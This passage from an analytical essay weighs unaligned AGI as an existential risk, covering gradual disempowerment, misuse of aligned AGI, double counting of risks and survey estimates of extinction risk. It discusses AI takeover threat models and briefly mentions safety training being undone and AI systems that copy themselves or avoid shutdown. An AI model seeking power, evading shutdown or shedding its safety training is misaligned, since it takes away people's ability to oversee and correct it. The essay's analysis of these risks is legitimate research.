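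But this is true only of a system that would win under almost any conditions. A weaker AGI might need a badly secured data centre, an army that had already handed over its weapons, or governments too hostile to each other to cooperate. People could then blame the catastrophe on careless generals or bad diplomacy as easily as on the AI. However, an engineered virus also needs airports, crowded cities and slow governments to kill billions of people, and engineered pandemics are still a sensible entry because they could not happen without the virus. The same reasoning applies to an AI takeover.

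### A risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses "risk factor" in Ord's sense, to mean something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the fighting, but the war might lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

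Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI may already be a risk factor, even without AGI. If American and Chinese leaders believe they are in an AI arms race, they may cooperate less and spend less on safety, whether or not the belief was true to begin with. AI also strengthens companies that governments already struggle to control. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Governments might have similar trouble making these companies follow safety rules. Automated surveillance also gives governments more power over their own citizens, which would help a tyrant.

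More capable AI could have stronger effects of this kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the example of AI that can locate nuclear submarines. This would weaken deterrence, which the Global Challenges Foundation also fears. If leaders merely suspected that an enemy could find all their submarines, they might put their weapons on hair-trigger alert and treat ambiguous signals as an attack.

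The main objection, raised by Noy and Uher, is that AI might also reduce other dangers, for instance by helping scientists design vaccines. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could do a lot of good and say they aren't trying to assess its net effect. Suppose AI raises the existential risk from nuclear war from 1% to 2%, but lowers the risk from pandemics from 3% to 1%. If the two can't both happen, the total falls from 4% to 3%. AI would still be a risk factor for nuclear war, and governments would still have a reason to restrict military uses while keeping medical ones. So the best reply is to name the particular use that raises the risk, rather than call AI in general a risk factor.

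Listing unaligned AGI as a risk factor has two further problems. Almost anything can be a risk factor, including a bad harvest or an incompetent president, so the label is a weak reason for giving something its own entry. Most of these effects also don't require misalignment. A system that finds submarines is doing what the navy using it asked, and the same is true of the systems behind many of the harms in RAND's chapter on AI.

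"Risk factor" therefore describes AI in general better than it describes unaligned AGI. But unaligned AGI can be both a risk factor and a direct hazard, just as alcohol both poisons people and causes car crashes.

### A slow process

Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, and governments spy on nearly everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

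She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. Survivors would still have farmland, libraries and thousands of years to rebuild.

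The story also contains a catastrophic event, the blackout. What happens slowly is that society becomes fragile enough for a blackout to destroy it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that doesn't need a trigger. They first observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and they might refuse an order or join a revolt.

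AI could remove this dependence step by step. Once it does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what they want. Governments collect taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't rely on taxing them. Finally, AI police and soldiers remove revolution as a last resort.

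People might not mind losing influence at first, since they could own shares or receive a generous state income and live better than ever. Later, AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the permanent loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe. Their view depends on the earlier question of whether surviving without power counts as one.

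No AI has to seek power or disobey anyone in this scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as something no single agent or defining event causes. Preventing it would largely mean managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. If each system does what its owner intends, "unaligned AGI" is the wrong name for the danger. Kulveit and colleagues mostly use "misalignment" here to mean that institutions no longer serve people, not that a machine has the wrong goals.

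A natural objection is that institutions keep each other in check. For example, a government could tax AI companies and share the money with everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem to the government, because citizens would depend on it for their income while it would no longer depend on them for taxes. Companies could also use their wealth to influence the government, as tobacco companies did for decades. The reply is plausible but not conclusive, because pensioners already depend on state payments and often have a lot of political influence. But pensioners live in countries that still need human workers and soldiers, and nobody knows how well voting would protect people in a country that needed neither.

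Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more basic objection that the scenarios in both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out people who notice what is happening and fight back. People's beliefs about a danger can change events before the danger arrives. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise produce protests, new political movements or bans while humans still have plenty of influence.

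This isn't entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that competitors will displace anyone who resists adopting AI, and that governments may use AI to stop protests before they grow. But until an AI police force exists, governments still need human taxpayers and soldiers, so people have the power to object, and the argument depends on competition discouraging them from using it. That is quite convincing for rival countries, which can't easily bind each other, but less so for companies in the same country, because one law can bind them all.

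Jedlička expects that the approach of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity" and which might involve major conflict. If so, people might avoid gradual disempowerment only by starting a war over AI, so he doesn't conclude that resistance would make the future safe.

Gradual disempowerment could count as a catastrophe under Ord's definition, because he dates slow catastrophes from their point of no return, even if nobody noticed that point when it came. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as meaning catastrophe in the sense of "a single decisive event", and treats this as a commitment to sudden disasters. But a decisive event needn't be sudden. A country may slide into dictatorship over 20 years and still pass a point after which no election can remove the ruler. Gradual disempowerment would need its own entry on a list of catastrophes, though, because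 it could happen even if all AI systems were aligned.

### Misuse of aligned AGI

Misuse, like gradual disempowerment, would remain a danger after someone solved alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue for a trade-off between misalignment and misuse. An AGI powerful enough to take over the world for its own purposes is also powerful enough to do so for its owner's. People can't carry out a long and complicated plan using a system they don't control, so unaligned AGI would be a poor tool for an aspiring dictator. Progress on alignment could therefore make a takeover by people more likely even as it reduces the chance of a takeover by AI.

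They don't think this is true by definition. An AGI aligned with everyone, rather than only with its owner, would not ignore anyone's interests. Much also depends on whether alignment is static or dynamic. A statically aligned AGI has goals that match its operators' goals now but may not change when theirs do, so it is hard to use for a plan that needs frequent revision. A dynamically aligned AGI keeps doing whatever its operators currently want, which is ideal for them but potentially terrible for everyone else.

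Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be controllable enough not to take over but too unreliable for anyone to misuse on a large scale. Or it could pose both dangers, by helping a terrorist make a weapon and later escaping human control.

Some current techniques seem to make the trade-off worse. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness training is meant to prevent misuse, but a little further training can undo it and leave a model that helps with almost anything. Developers can also alter a model's internal representations to make it more honest or less honest. Many safety researchers want AI systems to accept correction from humans, but a system that accepts it from its developers might also accept it from a dictator who had taken over the company.

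The best reply is that developers could give an AGI the goal of resisting misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that a superhuman system with this goal would usually succeed. But they doubt that developers will instil it reliably, and question whether anyone would want an assistant that refuses to do as it is told. They also admit that they examined only a few techniques in a fast-changing field, and that their conclusion is speculative.

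The trade-off affects whether "before alignment is solved" is the right condition to put in the entry. Suppose that the chance of existential catastrophe is 20% if AGI arrives unaligned and 8% if it arrives aligned, because somebody might misuse it. If each is equally likely, the overall chance is:

0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.14

In an invented example, AGI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, and the existential risk is 8% if it is aligned and 20% if it is not. The total risk is then 14%, and making sure that AGI is aligned would reduce it to 8%. The condition "before alignment is solved" correctly identifies the more dangerous case, but it leaves out more than a quarter of the total risk, which comes from aligned AGI. If aligned AGI also carried a 20% risk, the condition would make no difference. If it carried a 30% risk, people would be safer with unaligned AGI, which is hard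 to believe but not impossible.

### Whether the entry should read "AGI"

In their paper against racing to AGI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks:

- Misaligned takeover: an AGI with the wrong goals disempowers humanity.
- Misuse: a person or group uses aligned AGI to dominate everyone else.
- Preventive war: a country attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI first.
- Accumulated disruption: rapid advances in AI weaken society until it collapses, as in Kasirzadeh's story.
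- Gradual takeover by aligned AI: people hand over power bit by bit, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

They argue that technical alignment alone would remove only the risk of misaligned takeover. Aligned AGI might help with the other risks, perhaps by advising diplomats, but China and the United States would still have to reach an agreement, and legislatures would still have to pass laws. A race to build AGI leaves less time for both.

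Their list is a reason to shorten the entry to "AGI", which would bring in misuse and gradual takeover but still wouldn't clearly cover everything. A preventive war would probably start before anyone had built AGI, since its purpose would be to stop that from happening. Kasirzadeh's blackout doesn't require AGI either. "AI" would cover all five, but it would also cover problems such as biased hiring software.

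The five risks could be catastrophic without being existential. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people, a little over 1% of those now alive, or do something comparably bad. A preventive war on that scale would be one of the worst events in history, but humanity could probably recover from it.

Separate entries also pose a problem because the dangers overlap. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which arise from AI's effects on society as a whole. They warn that most real cases will combine several of these. For example, someone might misuse a system by corrupting its training, which would make it misaligned. They treat competition, accidents, corporate indifference and failures to cooperate as "risk amplifiers", which make all the other risks worse.

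Separate entries are probably better than a single one for AGI, because the dangers need different remedies. Alignment research is the obvious response to misaligned takeover, but it does little to avert a preventive war and might make misuse easier. A single entry for "AGI" wouldn't show these differences. If the only entry were "unaligned AGI", readers might think that alignment would make AGI safe, but adding an entry for misuse would fix that. An entry can be correct without covering every related danger, as in Ord's table, which gives natural and engineered pandemics separate rows.

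If a list has room for one more condition, racing may be more informative than unsolved alignment, since it plausibly makes all five risks worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing worsens the risk of misalignment because, if it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that slowing a race, or requiring outside experts to assess systems before release, would usually reduce both misalignment and misuse. These measures avoid the trade-off that some alignment techniques face between reducing misalignment and reducing misuse.

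### Counting one catastrophe twice

Suppose an unaligned AI starts a nuclear war that permanently destroys civilisation. This scenario could go under either entry in a list that includes both AI and nuclear war. Counting it under both would overstate the total risk.

Here are some invented probabilities of existential catastrophe over the next century:

- An unaligned AI causes one without nuclear weapons: 6%.
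- An unaligned AI causes one by starting a nuclear war: 2%.
- Humans cause one by starting a nuclear war without any help from unaligned AI: 1%.

Assume that at most one of these happens. The total risk is then 6% + 2% + 1% = 9%. But someone who asks AI experts about all the ways AI could cause a catastrophe will get 8%, and someone who asks nuclear experts about all the ways nuclear war could cause one will get 3%. Both answers are correct, yet they add up to 11%, because the 2% is in both. To get the right total, one has to subtract the overlap:

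P(AI or nuclear) = P(AI) + P(nuclear) − P(both) = 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.09

A simpler solution is to assign each catastrophe to only one entry. One can choose whatever started it, which here is the AI, or whatever did the damage, which is the nuclear weapons:

| Entry | War under both entries | War under AI only | War under nuclear war only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaligned AI | 8% | 8% | 6% |
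| Nuclear war | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Sum | 11% | 9% | 9% |

Both rules give the correct total, but unaligned AI appears eight times as dangerous as nuclear war under one and only twice as dangerous under the other. Anyone comparing two entries on a list therefore needs to know which rule its compilers used.

Treating AI as a risk factor is another way to avoid double counting. The list has a 6% entry for catastrophes that AI causes without nuclear weapons and a 3% entry for nuclear war, with a note that the nuclear figure would be 1% without unaligned AI. The total is again 9%, including the 2 percentage points that AI adds to the nuclear risk.

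The larger figures are still useful for deciding what to do. If nobody ever built an unaligned AI, the total would fall by 8 percentage points, from 9% to 1%. If countries abolished nuclear weapons, it would fall by up to 3 points, or less if the AI found another way to destroy civilisation. Either policy could prevent the same 2 points of risk, so doing both can reduce the total by at most 9 points, not 11.

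Adding can go wrong even if no catastrophe belongs under two headings. Someone who gave each of the five AI risks a 30% chance would get a total of 150%. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them happened would be:

1 − 0.70^5 ≈ 0.83

But the five risks may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against misaligned takeover could make misuse more likely, since people can only misuse an AGI that they can control. The total therefore depends on how the risks affect each other as well as on the five separate estimates. It would be higher than 83% if the risks tended to exclude each other, and lower if they tended to occur together.

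## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show

Most of the probabilities so far have been invented for illustration or are one person's judgement, like Ord's and Carlsmith's. Surveys and tournaments collect many people's judgements. They can show what informed people believe and how much they disagree, but they don't measure the risk itself.

### A conference poll in 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answer for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%, the same as for nanotechnology weapons and higher than for all wars (4%), the worst engineered pandemic (2%) and nuclear war (1%). The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

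The participants also estimated the chance that each hazard would kill at least a billion people. The median was 10% for nuclear war, ten times the figure for extinction, and 5% for AI, the same as for extinction. They apparently thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers to treat the results cautiously. The poll was informal, and all respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

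### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise from June to October 2022. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes 169 participants, who were either experts in fields related to existential risk or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast alone at first, then in teams of their own kind, and then in mixed teams.

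The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus. They offered cash prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Prizes for the long-run questions could not wait until 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the median answers on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

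| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biorisk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The intervals show how uncertain each group's median is given the group's small size, but not how uncertain the risk itself is, which is a much bigger problem. The AI experts' interval is so wide that it overlaps with the superforecasters', even though one median is about eight times the other.

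The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe about a 2% chance by 2100, and the AI experts gave it 12%. Both groups considered AI the most likely cause of extinction. The superforecasters considered nuclear war the most likely cause of a catastrophe, at 4%, which fits Ord's view that such a war would probably leave survivors.

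According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan to bring superforecasters and experts closer to agreement failed in most risk categories. After months of discussion, with money at stake, participants mostly believed what they had believed at the start. The arguments about AI didn't persuade the superforecasters, but that alone doesn't show the arguments are weak, since the superforecasters' arguments didn't persuade the experts either.

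In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. These results therefore don't settle the dispute by showing that one group forecasts better.

Both groups, however, underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that actually happened, and experts had assigned 24.6%.

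This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction, though perhaps not by much. If they had underestimated the chance of dangerous AI by the same factor of about 2.5, their 0.38% would become roughly 1%, still only a third of the AI experts' figure. The calculation is crude, because the ability to pass a maths test is different from the ability to overthrow humanity, but it suggests that the groups also disagree about how dangerous powerful AI would be once it existed.

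### Sceptics and the concerned

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

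The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would discover that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to this question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

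Weeks of structured discussion didn't close the gap between the sceptics and the concerned, though they should have reduced any misunderstanding of the arguments and any influence of like-minded company. The small effect of the cruxes suggests that the two groups didn't mainly disagree about the next few years of AI. They started from different assumptions about how often the world changes drastically and who bears the burden of proof.

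The groups were much closer on a broader question with a longer deadline. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The sceptics therefore saw a substantial long-term risk of severe harm from AI, even though they put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in 800.

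### The AI Impacts surveys

The tournament included fewer than 100 experts, and not all of them specialised in AI. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed far larger groups of AI researchers. Katja Grace led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in its *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method.

For the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues heard from 738 people who had published at two leading AI conferences. In October 2023 they heard from 2,778, after adding four more conferences and journals. They asked everyone to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also got questions about extinction, with the wording chosen at random:

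| Question in 2023 | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome of such machines is "extremely bad" | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The newest survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations and the analysis used 1,580 of the replies. On the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median estimate rose from 5% to 10%. With all three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

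The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A small change in answers can double the median because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would rise from 5% to 10% if a few more in every hundred did the same.

The mean is much higher than the median in both years because some people gave very high figures. In 2023 the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, so "AI researchers think there is a 10% chance of doom" is a poor summary of the group's views.

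Other answers in the surveys are less alarming. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% thought that misunderstandings of AI research explained people's concerns about future AI to a large extent or almost entirely. Grace and colleagues also asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The only one with a median estimate below 50% was taking actions to gain power, which is central to Carlsmith's argument.

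The researchers read a summary of Stuart Russell's warning about alignment, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

### Who answers

Only about 15% of those invited replied in 2023, and 10% in 2024. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

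Grace and colleagues compared the people who replied with those who didn't and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is only partly reassuring, because they could compare traits such as location and seniority but not the opinions of people who never answered.

One can at least work out how bad the problem could be. Take the 2024 mean of 18.3%, and suppose that all the people who didn't reply would have said 0.1%:

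0.10 × 18.3% + 0.90 × 0.1% ≈ 1.9%

Even on that extreme assumption, AI researchers' mean estimate of the risk would be about 2%. The median would fall to 0.1%, so a critic who prefers medians could still say that the typical researcher considers the risk small.

Selection can also leave out worried people. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find participants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's progress. These researchers might expect AGI sooner without expecting it to be dangerous.

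An audience survey at Harvard shows how large selection effects can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event on the subject, using an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who take the risk seriously are more likely to attend such an event.

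### What the wording does

AI Impacts' main question is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", while the 2008 poll and the tournament covered only extinction. The AI Impacts wording is closer to the usual definitions of existential risk, which include permanent subjection to AI. But it may not cover a takeover that leaves people comfortable, because "similarly" suggests that the disempowerment has to be about as bad as extinction. Two respondents who expected the same comfortable future could therefore give different answers.

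The AI Impacts question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 10% median is extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction a lower probability, 3%, but they were different people, answering two years earlier and with a deadline of 2100. It is fairer to compare answers from the same people. The tournament's AI experts thought a catastrophe, meaning the death of 10% of humanity, was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. Permanent disempowerment isn't the same as such a catastrophe, but including survivable outcomes probably raised the AI Impacts median too. A newspaper that reports that median as a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone is therefore overstating it.

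In the table of 2023 answers, the median in the third row is twice the median in the second. It should be no higher, because the third row covers only extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI, while the second covers those outcomes from AI advances in general. Separate random groups answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Most likely, mentioning loss of control gave people a vivid story to think about, while the general question left them to come up with their own.

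The format of a question also affects the answers. When the researchers had to divide 100% among five outcomes, they gave extremely bad ones a mean of 9%. When they considered extinction or disempowerment on its own, the mean was 16.2%. The first figure should have been higher, because the question with five outcomes told them to assume that the machines would exist, which should make disaster more likely. The more likely explanation seems to be that a number can look reasonable by itself but too high next to four alternatives, though some people may think that permanent disempowerment wouldn't be extremely bad.

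Limiting the question to the next 100 years changes the answers only slightly. The share of respondents who give a probability of at least 10% falls from 47% to 41%, and the median stays at 5%. Most respondents apparently think that if AI is going to ruin humanity's future, it will do so within that time.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a more basic complaint, that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. This may be true, but surveyors would struggle to find out whether researchers believe in a danger without mentioning it.

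Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named the threat to human existence, behind malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Portfolio, which gives the sample as more than 4,000, notes that this doesn't refute the AI Impacts figures. Somebody who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction from AI may still worry more about misinformation, which is happening already.

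### Newer polls and personal estimates

Several more recent polls use a looser definition of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates, see the group's answers and then revise. The experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that by the figure Carlsmith uses.

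Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on the newest poll, in which Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about self-improving AI systems between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. The sample is small, "major risk" is vague, and "plausible" is not a probability. Only 9.7% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative.

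The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals. According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of them thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Their answers combine a belief about the size of the risk with a view about how much risk is acceptable, so a respondent who puts the chance at 20% and another who puts it at 0.5% could both say it is too high.

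The public seems more worried than the experts. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 American adults said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. These respondents were probably expressing unease rather than all estimating a probability above 50%, since people who thought the risk was that high would probably behave differently.

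The most prominent estimate in September 2026 came from one person, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment. After his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, Hubinger said he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the time frame to "this decade", which, taken literally, leaves a little over three years instead of ten.

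Other insiders have given higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures differ in time frame and conditions, so they can't be averaged or ranked.

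Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews with current and former laboratory staff, who know a lot about current systems but are far from a random sample. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the interviewers admitted that they found people through their own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams were overrepresented.

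Asking language models doesn't help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Developers train these models on human writing, which includes a great deal about AI risk and quite possibly the earlier surveys, so agreement among the models is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had thought about the question separately.

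### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most influential scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

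The signatures are very good evidence that listing AI with pandemics and nuclear war is a respectable position among people who know the technology, but much weaker evidence that the position is right. People who disagreed had no way to register it, so the number of signatures doesn't show what share of experts agreed. The AI Impacts surveys are a better way to estimate that share, because they invited people based on whether they had published papers rather than whether they had an opinion about extinction.

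The statement also gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could sincerely sign it. It covers extinction from AI in general, so someone who feared only that terrorists would use obedient AI to make viruses could sign it too.

Critics have suggested that company leaders talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. That might explain a few of the signatures, but it hardly explains those of academics who have no products to sell.

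### Whether such numbers can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these figures. Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. There are no past cases of human extinction from AI and no well-tested theory for predicting it, so forecasters have only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on that judgement makes it look like a measurement.

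In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected examples of what happened to other species when a much more capable one appeared, such as the large animals that died out after humans arrived. The share of species that went extinct ranged from 0 to 67%. The weighted arithmetic mean was 6.69%, while the weighted geometric mean, which gives less influence to the highest values, was 0.524%. The choice between these two standard averages therefore changes the estimate by a factor of nearly 13. Applying either figure to AGI also assumes that the cases are comparable.

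Nor does a good record on ordinary questions prove that somebody can judge tiny probabilities. Suppose that a forecaster says 0.1% for each of 38 unrelated disasters, and the right figure is really 1%. The chance that none of them happens is:

0.99^38 ≈ 0.68

About two times in three, the forecaster will look perfect despite being wrong by a factor of ten. So the superforecasters' success with ordinary questions, though impressive, is little evidence of whether 0.38% is a better estimate than 3%.

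Policy depends on some judgement of the risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. A government that does nothing about unaligned AGI acts as if the danger were small or nothing could be done about it. If officials state a number, other people can at least see what they are assuming and argue with it. Hinton seems to take this view. He told the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but also that 10% within a decade wasn't an unreasonable estimate.

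This reply shows that rough probabilities can be useful, but it doesn't make them reliable. If a policy makes sense at a 10% risk but not at 5%, nobody should adopt it because of a poll. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be sensible across the whole range of estimates, such as requiring companies to secure their most powerful models, and their critics can probably agree with them on this. A permanent worldwide ban is much harder to justify unless we are fairly confident that the risk is high.

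### Distraction from present harms

Some critics think talk of extinction is harmful even if the danger is real, because it draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and the treatment of workers. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits.

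The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe in any case.

The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading some headlines. Politicians or funders, who have limited time and money, might still neglect present harms to work on extinction risk. But critics who claim this need evidence about laws and budgets, since ordinary readers don't seem to react the way they feared.

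### If the true figure is 0.1%, 1% or 10%

With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century would mean eight million expected deaths, a 1% chance 80 million and a 10% chance 800 million, without counting future generations.

The difference between these figures matters enormously for policy. Suppose that safe AGI would prevent six million deaths a year through better medicine, and that waiting would remove the risk completely. Someone who cares only about saving the lives of people alive now should then accept a delay of about 16 months if the risk is 0.1%, 13 years if it is 1%, and 133 years if it is 10%. (In the last case most of them would be dead before it ended, so the sum shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

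The exact probability matters less for deciding whether AI belongs on a list of existential risks. At 10%, AI would rank first on Ord's list, where he already puts it. At 1%, it would rank below engineered pandemics, which he puts at one in 30, but would still be ten times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. At 0.1%, it would be level with nuclear war and climate change, which few people object to listing.

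Even 0.1% is high compared with natural hazards. RAND's figure for asteroids about three kilometres wide is equivalent to a one in 100,000 chance of an impact per century, and such an impact might well leave survivors, so the 0.1% would be at least 100 times greater. If half of that 0.1% came from people misusing obedient AI, unaligned AI would still account for 0.05%, or 50 times the asteroid figure.

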